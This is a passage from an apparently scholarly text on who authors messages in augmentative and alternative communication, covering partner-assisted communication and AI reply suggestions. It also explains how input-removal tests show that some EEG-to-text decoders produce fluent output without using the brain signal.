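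Someone who answers with two buttons has none of these resources. They can reject every option on a list but cannot say that the list itself is wrong. An independent channel should therefore include a signal for "something else", and the partner should try a different kind of question after several refusals.

The partner must also treat the signals as answers. After Rob's stroke, hospital doctors inserted a catheter, and he kept pointing and objecting with his voice. The doctors attributed this to brain damage. Three days later they discovered that they had inserted the catheter wrongly and that he had been in pain the whole time.

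### Finishing someone's sentence

Partners often complete a sentence while the user is still typing it. Steven Bloch has studied this habit closely in the conversations of people with progressive diseases. In *Communication in MND*, a lecture on motor neurone disease, Bloch (2022) says that completing sentences this way may be a barrier for one couple and a help for another.

Completions tend to go wrong when the user changes the subject, or when the partner can't tell how a word fits into the sentence or where the sentence will end. This can happen to anyone who uses a communication board. Smith reprints a conversation in which a university student without a disability used one to tell her friends about her family's Christmas leftovers. She pointed to "4" and "5", meaning four or five days, and a friend said "Forty-five?" She pointed to "dog", and another friend asked whether she was getting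 a dog. She shook her head vigorously and kept going until they understood that the dog got the leftovers for dinner.

Users do not always confirm a completion. Bloch and Beeke (2008), in *Co-constructed talk in the conversations of people with dysarthria and aphasia*, studied two families, one of which included a person with dysarthria (unclear speech caused by problems with muscle control). In both families, two people could easily produce a single sentence together without the speaker explicitly accepting the partner's part.

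Friends without disabilities also complete each other's sentences, and their silence usually means that the completion was good enough. But silence is evidence of acceptance only if objecting would have been easy. Bloch and Wilkinson's *The understandability of AAC* describes two adults with dysarthria who regularly used a communication aid to clarify what their partners had not understood, so they had another way to communicate when speech failed. When Ruth does not respond to her brother's completion, he can't tell whether she agrees or is still spelling out her objection, so he should ask her and wait for her answer.

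### A paper by four authors

Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy, relied on other people to interpret his speech and gestures for 36 years before he had a communication device. When he called someone a bastard, with an expletive in front, the person repeating his words might say "Jamie doesn't like him". That kept the gist but not the strength of his feeling, and he had little means of restoring it. He now has several pages of swearing on his device. His partner, Emma Sullivan, still voices his ideas in meetings, sometimes after just a look from him, and he regards her as part of his AAC. If she gets something wrong, he can now use his device to speak for himself.

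*Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), written with two design researchers, describes how the group wrote the passages in Preece's voice. Preece does not read. The group combined sentences he had already composed with things said in their discussions, and edited them into sections of roughly a hundred words. They read each section with him and rewrote it, word by word, until he was satisfied.

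The short sections matter because someone listening to a draft has to remember a phrase to object to it, and a hundred words take well under a minute to read aloud. The paper prints these passages in bold to distinguish them from the text that the design researchers drafted. Preece and Sullivan did not start that text, but all four authors heard, reviewed and edited it.

The paper does not show the rejected drafts, so readers have to trust its account of this process. But there is good evidence that Preece could have objected. He rebuilt the whole interface of his device to suit himself, and he composes and performs stand-up comedy with it. A person can have a lot of help with a text and still be its author if they can say what is wrong with it and the helpers keep changing it until it is right.

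### The claim that every message has several authors

Smith writes that meaning is co-constructed in all interactions. The UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists opens its guidance on AAC by quoting Stephen von Tetzchner and colleagues, who describe an item on a communication aid as "a strategy to make another person infer a word." People who speak rely on inference too. "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window, but only if the listener takes it as one.

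It may be a mistake to look for a single author of a jointly built message. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Common ground in AAC*, describe earlier research on children with cerebral palsy who used speech devices with friends who could talk. The researchers suggested that it was less clear who owned each turn because the children worked together to bring the device into the conversation. Griffiths and colleagues also observe that AAC researchers now treat who the specific author is as less important when people agree on a meaning together.

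This is a good argument against crediting every word to one person. Rob's wife said "English muffin" and he said "yes", and neither of them produced the order alone. But suppose she had treated any sound he made as a yes. They would still have arrived at a meaning between them, but Rob would have got a muffin no matter what he wanted. In the real conversation, he could refuse each offer until she found the right one. The content of the order depended on what he meant, so he was its author by the dependence test.

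Even when a user and a partner build a message together, it matters whether the user can refuse the partner's guesses. Smith accepts that all meaning is co-constructed but still thinks ownership is a real problem for children who use communication aids. She asks whether a child who agrees with an adult's wording has actually said it.

### Saying yes too easily

A child may have a clear way of saying no and still not use it. Smith suggests several reasons. Agreeing is less work than trying again, and an adult's version may be more interesting than what the child had in mind, or may prolong an enjoyable conversation. Some children also strongly tend to comply with adults, particularly if they depend on those adults for nearly everything. Psychologists use the term "acquiescence" for a tendency to say yes regardless of the question.

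Acquiescence, or saying yes to wrong guesses as well as right ones, can make a child's yes much less reliable. Suppose a partner's guess has a one in four chance of being right, and the child accepts 95% of right guesses. If the child also accepts 5% of wrong guesses, an accepted guess is right about 86% of the time. If the child accepts 40% of wrong guesses, the figure falls to about 44%.

Leading questions make this worse. "You had a lovely time with Mari, didn't you?" invites a yes and assumes the time was lovely. A better partner starts with an open question, offers several possibilities and sometimes asks the same thing the other way round. If Sander says yes to both "Was it Mari?" and "Was it someone else?", the teacher still doesn't know who it was. Past refusals are also useful evidence. Sander had just rejected the kitchen, and Rob turned down four suggestions in a row, counting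 one the nurse had not yet made, so neither was simply agreeing with everything.

How much a partner should check depends on what is at stake. If Sander agreed too quickly about a game of lotto, no great harm would follow. But Kurlenkova (2021), who studied how partners prompt AAC users to repair their messages, warns that the way partners do this in official settings can affect people's lives.

### An AI system as the partner

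A suggested reply that Ruth can read and refuse meets some of the conditions that Sander's teacher met. Spelling gives Ruth an independent way to communicate, as long as the device enters the letters she selects. But her brother hears only the finished sentence, whereas anyone listening to Sander and his teacher would know which words were the teacher's. If the device speaks without waiting for Ruth, she has no chance to accept or refuse the reply.

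Systems that suggest messages are often weakest at revising their guesses. Predictive text changes its suggestions when Ruth types another letter, but if she ignores three suggested replies, the system may record only that she did not select them. It does not usually check whether they missed her meaning. Sander once described a frightening boat trip with the symbols for "gun", "afraid" and "ill", because he had no symbol for "dangerous". His partner had to consider that "gun" might not mean a gun, whereas a system that expands keywords could easily have produced a sentence about a shooting.

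Researchers can ask people to check AI-written summaries of what they said. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use AAC and had Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, summarize the interviews. The researchers emailed each person their summary and invited them to correct it or add to it. All nine could read, and they could reply to a person in their own time without going through Copilot. Seven responded. The other two may have been satisfied or busy, so their silence does not show that they accepted the summaries.

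Griffiths and colleagues argue that a language model could not achieve the therapist's level of co-construction in the photograph example, but this claim is too strong for the exchange they print. Current AI systems can process a photograph, ask an open question about it, highlight a person in it and keep the child's answers on the screen. Their simulations do not show otherwise, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to speak for an imaginary user and never to interview one. If an AI system asked how the child had felt and the child selected "nervous", the answer would be just as much the child's own.

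Their claim is more plausible for Sander's conversation, because his teacher had to notice a glance, connect it with a door and remember who worked behind it. Pease and Griffiths later made a narrower claim, that conversation partners draw on shared knowledge and earlier exchanges in ways that an AI "could not reasonably hope to emulate". But a camera and a staff list might be enough to find Mari, and neither paper tests such a system. The more practical worry is that manufacturers design predictive systems to save time by finishing messages. The therapist could also have saved time by finishing the child's story, but she wanted the child to tell it.

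### Who chooses the subject

Someone can author every answer they give and still have little influence over a conversation. Valencia, Pavel and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Agency in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, studied this influence in four groups of three people. They examined the social constraints on what AAC users can say, when and to whom, and not only the speed of the device.

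Rob could order breakfast, but one of the things he found hardest was introducing a new subject, because his words only worked as responses to someone else's. He could sometimes get his wife to tell a story about something they had done together, and then comment on her account. Ibrahim and colleagues report that children who use speech devices very rarely start a new topic in classrooms, even when teachers reserve turns for them. The three seven-year-old girls the researchers filmed at a British special school influenced conversations in other ways, using movements, sounds and timing to reject requests for clarification, draw in other people and interrupt the teacher.

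Software can also reduce this kind of influence without making anyone say something they didn't mean. Preece's device used to suggest "Emma" after he typed "I love you", until an update reset his predictions without warning. He can still type her name, so he remains the author of the message, but someone else decided how much work it would take. Suggested replies have a similar effect on Ruth. When her brother asks about Sunday, all three replies are about lunch. To tell him about her new neighbour instead, she has to spell it out letter by letter.

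## How much of a predicted message comes from the user

Ruth can spell out the news about her neighbour because her device enters whichever letters she selects. Other devices receive less input, perhaps a wavering glance, a few initials or a pattern of brain activity, and must predict the rest. They combine that input with a language model's prior estimate of what the user is likely to say. The share of the message that comes from the user can range from nearly all to none.

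### Weighing the input against the expectation

When Ruth's gaze wavered over the invitation to Sunday lunch, the language model's prediction outweighed her input. The same calculation can also leave her with no influence over the message. Suppose she is at a party, her brother asks whether she wants to stay or go, and her gaze wavers again. According to the device's records, her eyes move like this 60% of the time when she means "stay" and 20% of the time when she means "go". Her input therefore favours "stay" by three to one. But it is late, and the language model gives "go" a probability of 0.9 and "stay" 0.1.

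The system multiplies the two numbers for each word, following Bayes' rule:

"stay": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

"go": 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The total is 0.24, and "go" accounts for three quarters of it, so the device says "go" with 75% confidence.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, "go" is the best guess from this one glance, even though the glance leaned towards "stay". Suppose each of Ruth's glances leans towards either "stay" or "go", and that they lean towards "go" 80% of the time when she means "go" and 40% of the time when she means "stay". After a glance that leans towards "go", the system outputs "go" with 95% confidence. It therefore outputs "go" whichever way her eyes lean, so it is right nine times out of ten but wrong every time she wants to stay. Its answers fail the user condition of the dependence test, even though her input went into every calculation.

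More input would help. If a second, separate glance also favours "stay", the two words become equally likely, and a third raises "stay" to 75%. The RSVP Keyboard, a brain-controlled system, collects evidence this way. It flashes letters in quick succession while electrodes record the user's brain responses, and it may need several rounds to identify one letter. Gaines and Vertanen (2025) explain in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* that the keyboard adds a language model's predictions to the brain evidence so that it needs fewer rounds. With fewer rounds, the user has fewer chances to contradict the prediction.

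Prediction can also make likely text easier to enter without reinterpreting the user's input. In Dasher, another system that Gaines and Vertanen describe, the user steers a cursor through boxes containing letters, and more likely letters get bigger boxes. Unlikely letters are harder to reach, but the user still gets any letter they steer into.

### Counting choices in bits

Information theory can measure how much a user has specified. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of options adds one bit.

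Suppose Ruth's screen shows four suggested replies and a button for "none of these". Her choice among the five options carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If she takes the same option 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the others, the average falls to about 0.7 bits, because her choice is usually easy to guess. A keyword from a vocabulary of 10,000 words carries up to 13.3 bits, and three keywords carry up to 40, though common words carry less.

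The information a user adds by spelling also adds up. With the best language models Gaines and Vertanen tested, predicting the next letter was, on average, about as hard as picking from 2.2 equally likely letters. Each typed letter therefore added only about 1.1 bits to the model's prediction, compared with 4.8 if all 28 characters in the test had been equally likely. At 1.1 bits a letter, a thirty-letter message carries about 34 bits. Ruth would have to choose from a menu of five about fifteen times to specify as much.

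Unexpected choices carry more information than expected ones. If the model puts the chance that Ruth will accept an invitation at 97%, her acceptance adds less than a twentieth of a bit, while a refusal adds about five bits.

*How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of measure to brain scans. Three people listened to podcast stories in a scanner. A language model proposed wordings, and a second model calculated how well each one explained the recorded brain activity. To measure the second model's contribution, the researchers ranked the true passage among more than 140,000 others by how well each fitted the scan. For one listener, the better of two versions extracted about 13.9 bits from each two-second scan, roughly the information needed to pick one keyword from 15,000.

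That is a lot of information, but not enough to determine the wording. In one story, the speaker had no shoes and no wallet but was all right because she had her cigarettes. The text decoded from the same listener's scans was about someone who had no savings but could afford groceries and gas. The idea of getting by with very little was still there, but the facts were different.

### Measures of human contribution

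Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned the idea into a percentage. They start with how surprising the finished text would be if the model had received no human input, then calculate how much less surprising the input makes it:

human contribution = (surprise without the input − surprise with the input) ÷ surprise without the input

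Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. If a sentence has 40 bits of surprise without the user's keywords and 10 bits with them, the keywords account for 30 of the 40 bits, so the human contribution is 75%.

To test the measure, the researchers had language models polish complete human texts or write new ones from a summary, a title or just a subject. The scores fell as the human input shrank. The researchers also scored examples from real ChatGPT conversations, including an editing job at 92.86% and a piece of creative writing at 16.14%. Human judges then compared pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points, and 96% of the time they agreed with the measure about which text had the larger human contribution. Leaving out pairs with closer scores made agreement easier.

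A high score does not show which person contributed. If a care worker writes a detailed profile and the device drafts a message from it, the human contribution may be large, but none of it is Ruth's. The measure also tracks wording more closely than meaning. Changing "can" to "can't" may add only a bit or two of information to a long message, even though it reverses the meaning. Xie and colleagues warn that they are measuring information, not judging authorship or creative value.

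A message with very little information can still come entirely from the user. If a doctor asks Ruth whether she agrees to an operation and she selects "No" with a clear, steady gaze, her answer carries about one bit, but it is completely hers and probably matters more than anything else she says that week. In facilitated communication (FC), by contrast, a typed essay could contain thousands of bits without any of them coming from the disabled person.

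Bits are more useful for showing what a user cannot have specified. Suppose Ruth picks "Wouldn't miss Mum's roast! Shall I bring some flowers?" from a menu of five replies. Her choice could distinguish this reply from the other four, but she had no way to accept the invitation without offering to bring flowers, so she may have meant only to accept.

### What keywords and initials leave open

Ordinary word prediction leaves the user in control of each word, but it doesn't always save time. Gaines and Vertanen cite research in which word prediction made people faster or slower depending on when the predictions appeared and how people used them. Reading the list of predictions takes time, even when the right word isn't on it.

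KWickChat, the keyword system mentioned earlier, requires less typing. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) built it on GPT-2, an early language model, and gave the model the user's keywords, up to three previous exchanges and a short profile. In simulations with word prediction, it saved about 71% of keystrokes. The researchers did not test it with AAC users because they thought it wrong to burden people with an unproven system.

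The 71% depends on a generous definition of success. Shen and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if its word error rate was no more than 0.65. This rate is the number of word changes needed to turn the sentence into the intended one, divided by the number of words in the intended one. They give "Can I eat a burger" as an acceptable substitute for "I want to eat a burger". "I can come on Sunday" would also count as correct when the user meant "I can't come on Sunday", since only one word in five is wrong. Two human judges also compared the sentences' meanings and typically rated the best suggestion in each exchange 4 out of 5.

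In some of KWickChat's sample conversations, the profile interfered with the keywords. One imaginary user's profile mentioned rap music. When the conversation partner said he was in his home library, the user's keywords were "nice what book". Two of the four suggestions asked about the book, but the first was "that's nice. i am listening to rap music right now." Another profile mentioned that the user liked shooting a bow. The system turned the keywords "remodel bow hunting" into two sentences saying that the user did not have a bow. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-2 and make fewer such mistakes.

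SpeakFaster, a system from Google, expands the initial letters of words into full sentences. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "ishpitb", which the system expands to "I saw him play in the bedroom". The user sees up to five candidate sentences and can select one to speak. If a candidate is nearly right, perhaps with "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can ask for other words beginning with "b". The user can also spell any of the words, or all of them if every prediction fails. Cai and colleagues added these options so that nobody would reach a "dead end".

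In simulations using short, ready-made conversations, the system found about two thirds of the sentences from their initials and the conversation so far. From the initials alone, it found about half as many. The initials narrowed the possibilities a great deal, but the system could find many sentences only because the conversation made them likely.

Initials can also leave the most important part of a message ambiguous. "I can come on Sunday" and "I can't come on Sunday" have the same initials, "iccos". Ruth's five letters would rule out nearly every sentence in English without establishing whether she had accepted, so the answer she sent would depend on which candidates the system displayed and which one she selected.

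Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, tried SpeakFaster with their eye-controlled keyboards. In scripted conversations, the first man's speed rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute. When he made up his own replies, it rose from 4.37 to 6.38, but he gave so few replies that the increase could have been due to chance. The second man averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases, compared with his usual 8.1.

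The gains came from avoiding keystrokes, each of which took the first man about 3.5 to 5 seconds. He also needed about 13 seconds to find and select the right sentence from the list in scripted conversations, and 21 seconds in his own. For 19 people without disabilities who typed by hand on a phone, reading the list sometimes took more time than it saved. On average, they were 13% faster with a script and 10% slower without one, though the overall effect on speed was not statistically significant.

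### Replies drawn from the conversation

Other systems start from what the partner says. *Why So Serious?* (2024), a study of how AAC users make timely jokes with AI, describes an earlier system called COMPA. The user marks the part of the conversation they want to respond to and selects an intention, and COMPA suggests the beginning of a reply. This takes much less effort than spelling out a reply, but the user still chooses what to respond to and roughly how. A device that suggests replies to whatever its microphone last picked up leaves both choices to the software until the user selects a reply.

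Speed is especially important for jokes, because a remark that arrives a minute late is usually no longer funny. According to Weinberg's later research, some participants in *Why So Serious?* were willing to give up some authorship to make a joke on time, while others worried about authenticity.

A chatbot can draft replies to written messages too. In 2025 Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, invited questions on the social network X. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. "I am typing this with my brain," he wrote. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Elon Stan* that Smith used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft responses and explained, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

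Smith's implant let him enter text and Grok composed the message, but readers of his first statement could easily have mistaken the two for a single system. By accepting responsibility, he made himself the principal in Goffman's sense, the person who has to answer for the words. Whether he was also their author depends on what he gave Grok. The content was his if he told Grok what to say and it supplied the sentences, but if he gave it only the question, the content came from Grok, at least until he read the draft and decided whether it was what he wanted to say.

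*Let's look before we leap*, a paper from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, reports that professionals worry that language models may alter or invent content, while users worry about style and tone, and that people will unfairly doubt whether they wrote their own messages.

### What happened in daily use

Twelve AAC users were among the first to try live suggestions from a large language model, in a 2023 trial by Valencia and colleagues. For questions about themselves, they could give the model a paragraph of background, as Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your voice is your voice*. Their reactions to the trial cannot show how often people would accept suggestions in ordinary life.

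Weinberg and colleagues measured this for one person, Tobias Weinberg, the AAC user who trained a model on his own messages. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. Over seven months, his app stored 19,764 messages from face-to-face conversation, averaging 8.5 words each.

Knowing the app was storing his words changed what he said. Within two weeks he noticed he was avoiding swearing, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. He sometimes held back a remark because he did not want the model to learn it. Once, to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app so there would be no record.

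Weinberg and his colleagues then removed messages he didn't want to disclose, and an automatic filter for offensive language removed 269 more. The removals were partly for privacy, since the data had to be uploaded to OpenAI for training. Weinberg also didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, and preferred to make that decision himself. The resulting model was better behaved than he was, because a model trained on someone's own words reflects only the words that person was willing to have recorded and repeated.

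For the next three months, the app suggested a continuation after almost every word he typed. It based each suggestion only on the unfinished message, not the earlier conversation. He could accept all of a suggestion or only its first few words. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and in 114 of those he accepted the whole suggestion. Accepting a suggestion most often added one word, with an average of 7.5 and a maximum of 55. If his messages were as long as before, the model supplied about 2% of his words.

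Someone who ignores nearly every suggestion is clearly not accepting them out of habit, so he probably wanted the few he accepted. But he types about 31 words a minute without suggestions, so he hardly needs them. Ruth types 2 words a minute, and a nearly right sentence would tempt her much more. His acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of what hers would be.

Some suggestions changed what he said. As he was describing a study, the model offered "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He had not planned to say this, but it was accurate and he accepted it. He felt the final message still reflected what he meant. The idea came from the model, but he was well placed to judge it because he knew the study and could have typed something else.

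In another conversation, he explained his research in a mixture of Spanish and English and typed only 8 of the 25 words himself. The model did well because he had often explained his research before. Overall, though, he noticed the model pulling him towards familiar subjects and vocabulary.

Weinberg's conversation partners read his screen as he typed, so they saw suggestions he had not accepted and sometimes took them for his words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The friend was almost always talking to Weinberg, but could not tell which 2% came from the AI.

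### Why unusual messages suffer most

A good language model gives high probabilities to what people usually say, so it helps most with those messages. If it gives one word a thousand times the probability of another, the system will choose the less likely word only if the user's input favours it by more than a thousand to one. If the system shows a menu of words, the less likely word may not appear, and the user then has to spell it.

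The results from daily use fit this pattern. When Weinberg helped a friend fix some computer code, the model's suggestions were irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages, and the two he accepted added five words in total. During more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. For the first SpeakFaster user, the feature for replacing a wrong word produced the right one 58% of the time when he followed a script, but 21% of the time when he composed his own replies. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a mismatch between his vocabulary and the model's training data.

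Researchers cannot easily correct that mismatch. Gaines and Vertanen explain that messages from real AAC users are hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons, so researchers train and test with substitutes such as online chats, film subtitles and sentences written by paid volunteers. Training on the user's own messages makes a model more likely to predict that person's usual wording, but it does not help much with something they have never said before. Filtering the training data can also make a model less likely to predict ordinary remarks. Weinberg swears in everyday conversation, but he kept swearing out of the training data, so he has to type swear words himself.

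*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a worry among AAC users and practitioners that AI will make what AAC users say more alike. This could happen even if every user approved every message, because tired people will often settle for the expected reply when it takes one selection and an unusual one takes thirty.

Average accuracy hides errors on unlikely messages. The system that always answered "go" was right 90% of the time, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, but the system was wrong every time Ruth wanted to stay. The messages a model rates least likely may be the most urgent, such as a complaint about a carer, a refusal of treatment or a report of a new pain. Designers should therefore report accuracy on unlikely messages separately. They could also have the device ask again whenever the user's input favours one answer but the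 language model's prediction reverses it. At the party, Ruth would have needed to make two more glances.

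## Testing an AI system by removing or changing the user's input

A tester can blind a facilitator by hiding a picture from her. With a machine, a tester can go further by cutting off the user's signal, or replacing it with random numbers, and running the system again. If the communication aid still produces an equally fluent and specific message, the user's signal was not the source of the message. This input-removal test applies the user condition of the dependence test in its simplest form.

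Researchers have used such tests mainly on decoders that turn brain activity into text. These decoders need them because a language model writes the output, and nobody can tell by looking at a brain recording what that output should be.

### Scores that did not need a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Many studies of EEG-to-text decoding use ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from 30 people who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The decoder has to reproduce the sentence the person was reading. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that it could recover what someone had read, which is easier to check than what someone wants to say.

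The usual measure is BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence. Early systems scored a seemingly promising 40% or so, but their developers had used teacher forcing in the evaluation, which means giving the language model the correct earlier words in place of its own guesses. Developers commonly do this during training so that one mistake does not spoil the rest of the sentence.

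Suppose the correct sentence is "I can't come on Sunday." The system wrongly guesses "We" for the first word, but it then receives the correct word, "I", before guessing the second. After receiving "I can't come on", it has a fair chance of guessing "Sunday" without any brain signal. In real use nobody could supply the correct earlier words, because the device has to work them out from the user's brain signals.

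Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested how much the recordings contributed. They trained decoders on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each one on both. These are the BLEU-1 scores for a decoder built on BART, a language model that many of the earlier studies had used:

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
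| Real EEG | Real EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| Real EEG | Random numbers | 39.3% | 13.9% |
| Random numbers | Real EEG | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.7% | 14.2% |

The decoder that never received brain activity did as well as the one that received only brain activity. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores and made all four versions appear to work. For one lukewarm film review, the teacher-forced output was the same jumble of words whether the input was EEG or noise, with several of the right words in the right places. Without teacher forcing, the decoder turned the EEG for that review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" and turned noise into a sentence about a man who studied at the University of Virginia.

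A decoder built on another language model, T5, did about one percentage point better on real EEG than on noise. A version trained and tested entirely on noise was also only about a point behind, so the recordings added very little, if anything.

These results show that the decoders were not using the EEG, but the EEG could still contain usable information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models and again could not statistically distinguish real EEG from noise on ZuCo. They attributed this to the recordings, because the same person's brain activity for the same sentence varies greatly from day to day. They therefore made new recordings over eight days, in which volunteers repeatedly read sentences and then silently recalled them.

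They measured how closely each model's numerical representation of the EEG matched a representation of the sentence, instead of scoring written text. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 with real EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 with noise, so the recordings carried some information about the sentences. But Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that the sentences were repeated, so the result does not show that a decoder could write a new sentence from EEG.

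Some papers still report teacher-forced scores. *EEG-to-Text Translation* (Murad, Dahal and Rahimi, 2025) warns that teacher forcing can inflate results, but the 38% word-overlap score in its abstract was measured with teacher forcing. Without it, the score was 15.6%.

### Forcing a decoder to use the signal

A decoder can also score well by producing common words. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three decoders without teacher forcing, and the one with the highest BLEU-1 score produced the same sentence for every recording. The paper therefore used two measures on which such a decoder could not easily score well. Content recall is the percentage of the correct sentence's meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs, that appear in the output. The retrieval score is how often the output is closer to the correct sentence than to any of 23 others. The decoder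 that repeated one sentence had a retrieval score of 4.17%, the rate expected by chance (one in 24).

Wang and colleagues' own system, SemKey, first estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, whether its tone is neutral, its length and how predictable its wording is. A language model receives these estimates as written instructions. Many earlier systems placed the EEG data alongside the text, where the language model could give it almost no weight. In SemKey, the model has to look up information in the EEG each time it chooses a word.

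| Decoder | Content recall, real EEG | Content recall, noise | Retrieval, real EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decoder, same sentence every time | 2.04% | 2.04% | 4.17% |
| GLIM, a 2025 system | 1.24% | 0.56% | 10.74% |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% | 16.24% |

When Wang and colleagues fed noise to GLIM, it still wrote fluent sentences that began "He was". Given noise, SemKey produced strings such as "W. W. W.", and its retrieval score fell to chance. When they removed the forced lookup, SemKey's retrieval score with real EEG dropped from 16.2% to 9.2%, and its sentences became much more alike. The forced lookup therefore made the output depend more on the signal.

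The output was still mostly wrong. A content recall of 2.71% means that about one meaningful word in 37 appeared. One participant read a sentence that gave Aldous Huxley's dates of birth and death and described him as a British writer who had emigrated to the United States. SemKey's sentence was also biographical, but it described "Nicola Carvinsky", an American politician, actress, producer and writer with different dates. A listener would have no reason to doubt it.

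A decoder could also score 16% on retrieval by identifying only two broad properties of a sentence. SemKey identified the topic, which was either biography or film reviews, 84% of the time. If the 24 candidates were evenly split between the topics, a decoder that always identified the topic and nothing else would pick the right sentence one time in 12, or 8%. If it also identified a property that halved the list again, such as whether the sentence was long or short, it would score about 17%.

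A decoder's failure on noise is fairly weak evidence that it works. Random numbers look nothing like EEG, so a decoder may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, regardless of what it extracts from real recordings. A stricter test swaps in a real recording that belongs to a different sentence. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) shuffled the recordings among the test sentences ten times and compared the results with those from the correct pairings. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend a comparison with "matched uninformative inputs".

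Another comparison removes the brain data but keeps the language model's other inputs. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) ran the language model with the same instructions and sentence length as the full decoder. Keeping the length matters because a recording's duration can reveal roughly how long a sentence was without revealing anything about its meaning. In *EEGHyena2* (2026), a language model that received only the opening words and a length limit beat the EEG decoder on several measures of overlap and recovered slightly more of the remaining content words. The decoder did better on precision and word order.

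Another useful test is to see what the language model could do with perfect input. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a decoder that extracts keywords from EEG and expands them into a sentence, and compares its keywords with random ones and with the correct ones. If a system writes the wrong sentence even from the correct keywords, better electrodes will not fix the error.

### Copying sentences with an implant

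Electrodes inside the brain pick up much clearer signals. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial. He is paralysed and his speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a decoder estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn these into words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

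The researchers measure accuracy with cued copying, in which the man tries to say a sentence shown on a screen and they compare the decoded words with the original. The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Cued copying works like a message-passing test, provided the decoder has no access to the sentence on the screen. A language model could not guess a series of unseen sentences almost word for word, so the content must have come from his attempts to speak.

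He also used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, producing 183,060 sentences and 1,960,163 words. The researchers had no original to compare these sentences with, so he rated each one himself. He rated 53.3% as completely correct and corrected another 12.9%. A further 26.1% were mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong.

These sentences averaged about 11 words. If the decoder got 99.2% of words right and the errors were spread evenly, about 92% of the sentences would have been perfect. Part of the gap arose because he used an older decoder for most of the period, and it had a serious software fault for some of that time. He also switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently, which was faster and less tiring. In copying tests, the decoder got 96.5% of silently mouthed words right, which would make about 68% of 11-word sentences perfect.

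Free conversation is also harder than copying. Card and colleagues found that accuracy varied with fatigue, topic and sentence length. In a questionnaire published as a supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), the man suggested that most of the completely wrong sentences came from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Someone copying a sentence doesn't have to search for a word. The man also noticed that the decoder did worse on sentences of three words or fewer, because they gave it less context.

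About a year after the operation, the researchers began feeding recently decoded sentences to the language model to help it choose between possible wordings. This probably prevents many errors in conversation, but it could also lead the model to favour a reply that fits the conversation over the one he meant. Asking him to copy sentences from a screen is a poor test for this problem, because those sentences aren't replies to anything.

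His own ratings are better evidence because he has just tried to say the sentence, can read the output, and rates it with his eyes, an independent channel. The researchers asked him to be strict enough to reject "cat" if he had said "cats", but they acknowledge that they could not check his ratings. Nobody else can easily spot the errors. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, and a reader can only guess which words were wrong.

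The implant went through an accidental input-removal test. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), Card and colleagues told a reviewer that when the man fell asleep with the decoder on, it sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense sentences. They counted 3,714 sentences from when he was apparently tired or asleep and 139,364 from when he was alert, based on whether the eye tracker could find his gaze. Nonsense is a relatively safe failure because a listener would probably discount it. If the language model had turned the same stray activity into "Yes, see you there!", his family might have believed it.

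### Giving the user one fact and the system another

An aid that uses a conversation, a profile or old messages should be tested to see what happens when this context is wrong. In Griffiths and colleagues' chat, ChatGPT replied for a user who had entered nothing, so the chat could not show whose content prevails when the user and ChatGPT both contribute.

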